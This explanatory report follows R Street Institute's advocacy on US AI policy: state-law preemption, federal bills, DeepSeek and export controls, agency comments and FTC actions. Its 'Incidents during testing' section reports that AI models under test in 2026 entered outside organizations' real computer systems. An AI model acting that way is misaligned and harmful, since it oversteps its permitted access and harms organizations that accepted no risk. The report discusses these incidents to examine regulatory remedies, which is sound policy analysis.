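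The two sides also disagreed about lawsuits. Hank Johnson of Georgia, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, cited *Riegel v. Medtronic*, a 2008 case in which the Supreme Court read a federal ban on state "requirements" to include common-law duties. He feared that a careless preemption law would block suits by parents whose children had died after using chatbots. Richards added that AI companies would raise preemption as a defense in case after case, making even successful suits slower and more expensive. Frazier replied that common law survives unless Congress very clearly removes it. Congress could settle much of this dispute by explicitly exempting lawsuits in the bill, and Thierer seemed willing to accept that. He told Issa that courts should "throw the book at bad actors" and that civil rights, fraud, competition and consumer protection laws would be exempt from preemption.

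Richards was open to some preemption. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, asked how a company could train one model if 17 states each demanded different tests. Richards admitted that this would be very challenging and said he would welcome a reasonable federal AI law that displaced state ones. He also thought states should lead mainly on the deployment of AI, not its creation, which is close to Thierer's division between use and development. But the two disagreed about AI-specific state laws on use. Richards thought, for example, that courts need specific rules on filings with citations invented by AI because general laws would not be enough.

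Lieu told Thierer that the moratorium had failed and asked what Congress should regulate instead. Thierer suggested building on ideas from California and New York in federal law, along with targeted statutes such as the TAKE IT DOWN Act. These proposals were very different from a pause on new rules. When Issa asked about national standards, Thierer said nobody would want 50 versions of the Food and Drug Administration or the Federal Aviation Administration. The comparison supports a single national rule but is awkward for R Street, because both agencies require companies to get approval before selling many of their most important products, and Thierer opposes such a system for AI.

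He also repeated his count of the world's largest digital technology companies. R Street Institute's *Testimony in Review* later presented it as a count of the largest "AI companies", though he had not described them that way.

### The executive order and the 2026 bills

Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans in Congress were seeking preemption again by November. They had not succeeded when President Trump signed an executive order on December 11, 2025. The order told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws. It also threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with such laws. Thierer had suggested in September that the Justice Department and the FTC might look into state AI laws that could violate the Constitution's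 limits on burdening interstate commerce.

The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal move toward preemption since then. It argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC is right that an executive order cannot repeal a state law. The government has to win in court, and in 2023 the Supreme Court let California keep a pork rule that affected farmers nationwide. The outcome in court is therefore uncertain, and Thierer had already told Congress not to wait for the courts.

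Representatives Jay Obernolte, of the House task force, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft on June 4, 2026. It would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years but leave state laws on the use of AI in place. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that, in exchange, frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. These are risks of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

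The draft would replace frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois with federal standards that state attorneys general could help enforce. In this respect, it resembles Thierer's September plan. The draft would probably interfere less with a law like Colorado's, because requiring companies that use AI to conduct impact assessments does not regulate how models are developed. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the states' minimum standards into a federal maximum.

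A week later, in *AI Preemption in Exchange for Unconstitutional Online Safety Bills* (2026), R Street's Josh Withrow and Thierer told companies and lawmakers to refuse a different bargain. News reports said the White House might offer technology companies some preemption if they supported three online safety bills. Withrow and Thierer argued that one of these, the Kids Online Safety Act, would have the government decide which speech harms children, and that another would make app stores check every user's age. They also expected "Swiss cheese" preemption, which would leave existing state rules in force and add new federal ones. R Street evidently wanted preemption, but not if it meant giving up its positions on free speech and privacy.

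On July 23, Obernolte and five cosponsors, including Trahan, introduced part of the June draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would set national standards for independent audits, transparency and incident reporting by frontier developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). But in late September, News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) predicted that Congress would do nothing on AI before the elections except perhaps pass a weak measure on electricity costs.

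Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. In the R Street Institute's *What the Midterms Mean for Technology and AI* (2026), Thierer predicted investigations and subpoenas instead of a comprehensive federal law. He expected states to pass more rules on chatbots, deepfakes and algorithmic pricing, and to start regulating robots. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), Smith agreed that the state patchwork would continue but thought a federal standard was possible. Any such law would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Londono saw that as a chance for a light-touch compromise in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026). To get the preemption it now wants, R Street will probably have to accept more federal regulation than Thierer proposed in 2024.

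### Incidents during testing

In 2026, AI models under test entered outside organizations' real computer systems. These incidents are a problem for a plan that relies mostly on remedies after harm. Because they happened during testing, rules aimed at finished products would have come too late. The affected organizations were not customers and had accepted no risk. They could sue for negligence, but they would first have to discover the intrusion and trace it to a model. Federal computer crime law is a doubtful remedy because it mainly punishes intentional break-ins, and a developer may not have intended one.

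The incidents weaken the case for the 2024 moratorium most, because it would have blocked new safety rules without specifying when they could resume. By contrast, the space act that Thierer cited as a model let regulators act after a dangerous near miss in flight. The September 2025 plan is better suited to such incidents because it allows for federal transparency rules and makes CAISI responsible for frontier safety. The incidents also support Thierer's view that the federal government should handle this, since a model can enter a computer in any state. But CAISI would need to know what happens inside developers' tests, which probably requires mandatory incident reports and some power to inspect safeguards before a test begins.

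R Street's main target that September was a much more drastic proposal, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. It would pause advanced AI development indefinitely, create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence and punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison. In R Street's *The Sanders-Casar "Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act" is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), Thierer and Nicholas Thielman warned that the bill would damage economic growth, national security and free speech. They also pointed out that Sanders wanted to fund public programs from the profits of an industry he was trying to restrain. Those are serious objections to an open-ended pause, but they are much weaker against a duty to report incidents or secure a test.

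## 2025 and 2026: advice to the White House and federal agencies

President Trump ordered an AI Action Plan in January 2025, three days after he revoked Biden's executive order on AI. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) then asked the public what the plan should contain. R Street replied with two comments in March.

### The AI Action Plan

In the R Street Institute's general comment, Thierer again asked for federal preemption or a learning period moratorium, and also advised the White House on how to direct its own agencies. He modeled this advice on a 2020 memorandum from the first Trump administration, which told agencies to compare an AI system with whatever it would replace. Under that test, an agency would judge a driverless car against human drivers rather than against a car that never crashes. The test is a useful addition to his case against precautionary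 regulation because it gives officials something to measure, although they would need good data on both the AI system and what it would replace.

Thierer welcomed the AI Safety Institute in 2024 but later became less enthusiastic. He pointed out that the Biden administration had created it "without statutory authorization" and asked the White House to work with Congress to keep NIST's approach voluntary.

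Brandon Pugh and Haiman Wong wrote the second comment (R Street Institute, 2025), which proposed a larger role for the government than the first. They wanted the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to develop voluntary AI security frameworks for industries such as energy and finance. They also asked for a national privacy law with data security requirements and suggested exploring restrictions on foreign models, such as those from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

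Their most unusual idea was to match legal protection to risk. Developers of lower-risk open models, such as educational tools, would get broader protection from lawsuits when other people misused their work. But someone would have to sort the models by risk before any harm occurred, and Thierer usually opposes that kind of advance judgment. Users can also retrain a harmless teaching model for other purposes.

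The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on July 23, 2025. It agreed with R Street on some points and ignored others.

| R Street's request, March 2025 | White House plan, July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Support open models | Agreed |
| Review federal rules that hold back AI | Agreed; OSTP would ask the public to identify them |
| Preempt state AI laws or pause new ones | Partial; agencies would consider a state's AI rules when awarding some federal money |
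| Develop security guidance for each industry | Partial; a new center would share information about AI threats to critical infrastructure |
| Ease Biden's export controls | Mixed; the administration had dropped his latest rule in May, but the plan called for stricter enforcement on advanced chips |
| Attract skilled foreign workers | Not included; the plan focused on training Americans |
| Treat AI training as fair use of copyrighted work | Not included |
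| Pass a national privacy law | Not included |

The matches are weak evidence of influence. OSTP received more than 10,000 comments, and several of R Street's requests were common among technology companies. The administration already held some of these views; Thierer noted that Vice President JD Vance had "strongly supported open-source AI". But both comments ended with a notice letting the government reuse their contents without attribution, so the lack of credit to R Street doesn't rule out borrowing. The moratorium and the tiered liability shield would have been easier to trace to R Street, but the White House adopted neither.

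### DeepSeek and export controls

DeepSeek released R1, a powerful open model, on January 20, 2025. On April 8 Thierer told a House Science subcommittee that he was "as stunned as all of you" at how fast China had caught up. Ten months earlier he had told the Joint Economic Committee that American developers were lucky not to have to worry about such a surprise. In April he also listed new models from Alibaba, Tencent and the start-up Manus, released within two months of R1, and argued that "traditional containment strategies won't work". He wanted the United States to compete by supporting open models, expanding its energy supply, attracting foreign talent and stopping the growth of state AI rules.

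Two other witnesses gave more modest estimates of DeepSeek's progress. In *Written Testimony of Tim Fist*, Fist (2025) of the Institute for Progress, an innovation policy think tank, judged DeepSeek's most impressive advances comparable to American models from mid-2024, about eight months behind the leaders. He based the estimate on V3, the model from which DeepSeek built R1, and drew partly on an essay by the head of Anthropic. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, but Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies also compared DeepSeek's January models to the best American ones from the previous summer.

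Allen also explained in *DeepSeek* why the company's famous training cost of about $5.6 million was misleading. The figure comes from multiplying 2.788 million hours of chip time by an estimated $2 an hour, and covers only the final successful run of the main training stage. It excludes hundreds of earlier experiments and the fine-tuning that followed. Thierer wrote in his statement that R1 had matched leading American models "at a lower cost". According to the R Street Institute, when the committee's chairman, Brian Babin, asked about DeepSeek's figures, Thierer replied that public data could not verify them.

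The witnesses also disagreed about what DeepSeek's success showed about export controls. Allen said Nvidia had modified its chips to fall just within the 2022 U.S. limits. The United States banned the modified chips in October 2023, after Chinese companies had bought enormous numbers of them. DeepSeek says it trained its models on these chips, so its success is partly evidence of a loophole and does not prove that controls cannot work. Fist considered the controls the main obstacle to Chinese parity, and quoted DeepSeek's founder as saying that the company's problem was the chip embargo, not money.

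Thierer had accepted in March that some hardware controls would still play a role, and Fist agreed that controls were no substitute for competing. In late 2026 the best Chinese models still trail the strongest American ones by some months, so it was premature to say they had "caught up". The gap alone doesn't show how much of the American lead comes from the controls.

At the same hearing, Thierer praised Utah for studying AI, reviewing its existing rules and letting companies experiment in a regulatory sandbox, where the state relaxes some rules during a trial. Utah's approach could produce the evidence that his "learning period" was supposed to provide, so a national moratorium would need to allow it.

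### Research on agents and audits

In the spring of 2025 the government also asked for advice on its plan for AI research over the next three to five years. Officials promised in the Federal Register (2025) notice to consider responses to the earlier Action Plan request too. Wong nevertheless wrote a separate R Street Institute (2025) filing, dated May 29, arguing that the government should pay for research that companies have little commercial reason to do.

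Wong's main example was AI agents, systems that can plan and act with little supervision. She wrote that many of their emerging risks "lack clear ownership and liability". The admission is important for R Street because remedies after the fact depend on knowing who is responsible. If an agent acting for one company uses another company's software and damages a third company's files, the victim may not know whom to sue.

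Wong proposed research on permanent identifiers for agents and on logs that record their tasks, memory and use of outside services. Investigators could use these to trace an action to a particular agent. She also wanted secure test environments where researchers could watch agents work with people and with one another. Developers would not have to adopt the results of the research. In 2026, CAISI issued its own request for information on agent security.

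Wong asked the government to fund better measures of AI security and continue work on voluntary evaluation standards. Thierer had argued in 2023 that auditing was too immature to mandate. If that work succeeded, his objection would weaken, and R Street would have to rely more on its other arguments against mandatory audits.

She also proposed automated tools to check open models, datasets and code for tampering, and said the government could encourage such tools through competitions. According to *R Street urges federal research strategy with focus on open-source AI*, the software trade group BSA emphasized different priorities, including continued support for the AI Safety Institute and a larger National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing power.

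### The government's own use of AI

On June 5, 2025, Thierer told the House Oversight Committee that federal agencies should adopt AI faster. The government was spending more than $100 billion a year on information technology and cybersecurity, about 80% of it to keep existing systems running. In *Adam Thierer Congressional Testimony*, Thierer (2025) asked Congress to simplify purchasing, make government data easier for AI systems to use, and train federal workers. He also wanted agencies to improve the security of their technology.

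Thierer's estimates of the benefits came largely from interested parties. Accenture, a consulting firm that sells technology services to the government, predicted productivity gains of up to $532 billion a year by 2028. That is more than five times the government's annual technology budget, so gains that large would require big improvements in nearly everything agencies do. Thierer also cited a British government trial in which AI tools saved civil servants two weeks of work a year. The trial is better evidence that the tools can help, but it relied on workers' own estimates.

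He used the hearing to make a new argument for preemption. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, had estimated that overriding state AI rules would improve federal finances by up to $269 billion over ten years. It expected vendors with lower compliance costs to charge the government less, and higher productivity to bring in more tax revenue. The first effect is plausible if state rules raise vendors' costs and competition makes vendors pass on the savings. But the figure is an upper limit from a group that wanted preemption, and it covers only the federal budget, so it leaves out any harm the state rules would have prevented.

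The Democrats were more worried about how the government was already using AI. Their witness was Bruce Schneier, a security expert at Harvard. Stephen Lynch of Massachusetts, the senior Democrat at the hearing, named him among the experts warning of "gaping" holes in federal cybersecurity. Lynch blamed the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team associated with Elon Musk, and cited reports that it had put Americans' personal information into unvetted AI software. Before the witnesses spoke, he tried to subpoena Musk, according to the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *The Federal Government in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

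Thierer's statement did not mention DOGE. Faster purchasing and more accessible data would make government AI more useful, but they would also make the mistakes Lynch described easier to make. At least for systems that handle personal records, agencies would first have to make the security improvements Thierer listed.

### Federal rules that hinder AI

In September 2025 OSTP asked which federal rules were holding back AI, fulfilling a promise in the Action Plan. The R Street Institute (2025) responded on October 27 with requests on energy, driverless cars, cybersecurity and copyright.

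Its energy request dealt with delays of up to five years in connecting new power plants to the grid. The projects waiting for approval have more than twice the capacity of all existing American power plants, although many will never be built. R Street asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates interstate electricity, to create a faster route for plants that serve AI and can show they have the necessary technology and money. Checking readiness would help clear out speculative projects. A free-market rule would open the route to any plant that was ready, so reserving it for AI is harder to defend, especially since R Street objected in the same comments to state policies that treat AI facilities worse than other large industrial customers.

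The request on driverless cars was more persuasive. Federal safety standards assume a human driver and require equipment such as a steering wheel and brake pedals. A company can apply for an exemption, but only for 2,500 vehicles a year. R Street wanted Congress to raise the limit to at least 100,000 and give regulators six months to decide on each application. This would mainly help companies building vehicles without human controls, because ordinary cars fitted with self-driving equipment already have them. Manufacturers would still have to show that their vehicles were at least as safe as the standards require, so R Street was accepting approval before sale in a field where regulators know what to test for.

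On cybersecurity, R Street focused on FedRAMP, the program that approves cloud services for federal agencies. Approval takes six to 18 months, and R Street wanted it to take 30 to 90 days for routine office tools. It argued that AI models are retrained continuously, so a review of one version is soon outdated. That is exaggerated, since most commercial models stay fixed between releases, but vendors update their products much faster than FedRAMP can review them. R Street proposed that reviewers examine how a vendor develops and secures its systems, with automated monitoring afterwards.

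In 2023 Thierer had urged regulators to judge an AI system by its performance, not by how its developer built it. R Street could reply that the government, as the customer here, may set conditions on what it buys. R Street also asked the White House budget office to make AI vendors demonstrate good security practices, which it had not proposed for federal contractors in 2023.

The copyright request was mostly a matter for the courts. R Street wanted judges to treat AI training as fair use, which allows some copying without permission. It also wanted them to reject "market dilution", the theory that training can harm authors by leading to a flood of competing work. R Street argued that copyright does not protect anyone from competition, and compared AI to photography and the printing press. The comparison leaves out that AI, unlike a camera, needs copies of authors' books to work.

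R Street quoted a June 2025 ruling that called Anthropic's training "quintessentially transformative", but did not mention that the same judge had refused to accept fair use as a defense for the company's library of pirated books. The same month, another judge in that court ruled for Meta on the evidence before him, but said market dilution could be a strong argument in other cases. The law was less settled than R Street's comments suggested, and OSTP could do little to clarify it.

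EPIC asked OSTP to abandon the inquiry. In its *Comments from the Electronic Privacy Information Center*, EPIC complained that OSTP had asked only which laws hinder AI, not which new protections people need. It listed harms from opaque decisions about jobs and housing and from chatbots used by children. It also argued that removing existing rules would punish companies that had spent money complying with them.

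EPIC was right that the question was one-sided, because a review that counts only the costs of rules will make almost any rule look bad. But EPIC did not discuss particular rules in detail. Its argument about past spending would justify keeping even a rule that no longer served any purpose, and it offers little reason to require a steering wheel in a driverless vehicle.

### The FTC and AI accuracy

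On July 1, 2026, the FTC proposed a policy on companies that secretly make their AI systems less accurate. The proposal relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair and deceptive business practices. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) explains the theory that, because AI companies advertise their products as giving the best answers they can, steering a model away from a correct answer without telling users may deceive them.

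The FTC also suggested that a company might break federal law by following a state AI law. For example, if a state required a developer to adjust a model's answers to avoid discrimination, and the developer did so without telling users, the FTC might call the adjusted answers deceptive. EPIC (2026) rejected that suggestion as false.

Purnell and Thierer shared the FTC's concern about state laws but warned that the proposal would open a "Pandora's Box". They objected to federal officials looking for answers distorted by hidden ideological aims, and argued that Section 5 was "not a blank check" for policing speech. ICLE's *Geoffrey Manne and Ben Sperry Cited in R Street Comments* reports that they also doubted the FTC could prove deception from a model's ideological design or output. Someone can check an advertisement's promise of 99% accuracy on a medical test, but a general promise of helpful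 answers is much less specific about how a chatbot should discuss abortion or immigration.

Thierer had told NTIA in 2023 that agencies needed clear direction from Congress before requiring audits. R Street held a Republican-led FTC to a similar standard on speech. The Cato Institute, Thierer's former employer, also urged restraint under Section 5. EFF (2026), a digital rights group that filed with Public Knowledge and Fight for the Future, went further, arguing that the proposal violated the First Amendment and asking the FTC to withdraw it.

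R Street was less strict about the FTC's power over the states. Purnell and Thierer said Congress was ultimately responsible for dividing authority between the federal government and the states, but encouraged the FTC to address "state violations of interstate commerce" in the meantime. The constitutional power they cited belongs to Congress, and Section 5 governs businesses, not state legislatures. EFF made the better argument, that the FTC could not preempt state AI laws Congress had left in place. R Street would probably have made the same objection if a Democratic FTC had tried to override state laws that limited regulation.

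R Street's evidence on the states had improved only slightly since 2025. R Street reported more than 1,800 pending AI-related "laws" across the country and acknowledged that some were not regulatory. It asserted that most were regulatory but gave no count.

Josh Withrow wrote two more comments to the FTC that fall. In September, *R Street Comments on FTC's Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (Withrow, 2026) responded to a proposal on using personal data to set different prices for different customers. In November, *R Street Institute Comments to FTC on ANPRM Impersonation* (Withrow, 2026) addressed fraudulent advertisements that impersonate governments and businesses. AI can make such advertisements easier to produce, but the fraud does not depend on it. The impersonation notice was an early step toward a binding regulation, unlike the policy statements on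 accuracy and pricing.

### The investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

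The investigation supports part of R Street's case. Thierer had cited the law on unfair and deceptive practices as one reason AI did not need a new regulatory system, and the FTC opened its inquiry without a new AI law. But a subpoena shows only that the agency can demand information. To win a deception case, the FTC must show that a company misled consumers about something that mattered to them. To win an unfairness case, it must show substantial harm that consumers could not reasonably avoid. Those standards fit a company that lied to its customers about safety much better than one whose model broke into a stranger's computer during a test.

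The FTC's penalties are also limited. It usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, and in 2021 the Supreme Court took away the agency's main way of getting money back for consumers. The FTC can still order a company to change its practices and seek fines if the company disobeys.

Such an order could still have a large effect. Anthropic said the investigation might bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models. An investigation can change a product much as a regulation would, while giving developers less warning of what the government expects, though R Street generally treats enforcement after the fact as the lighter approach.
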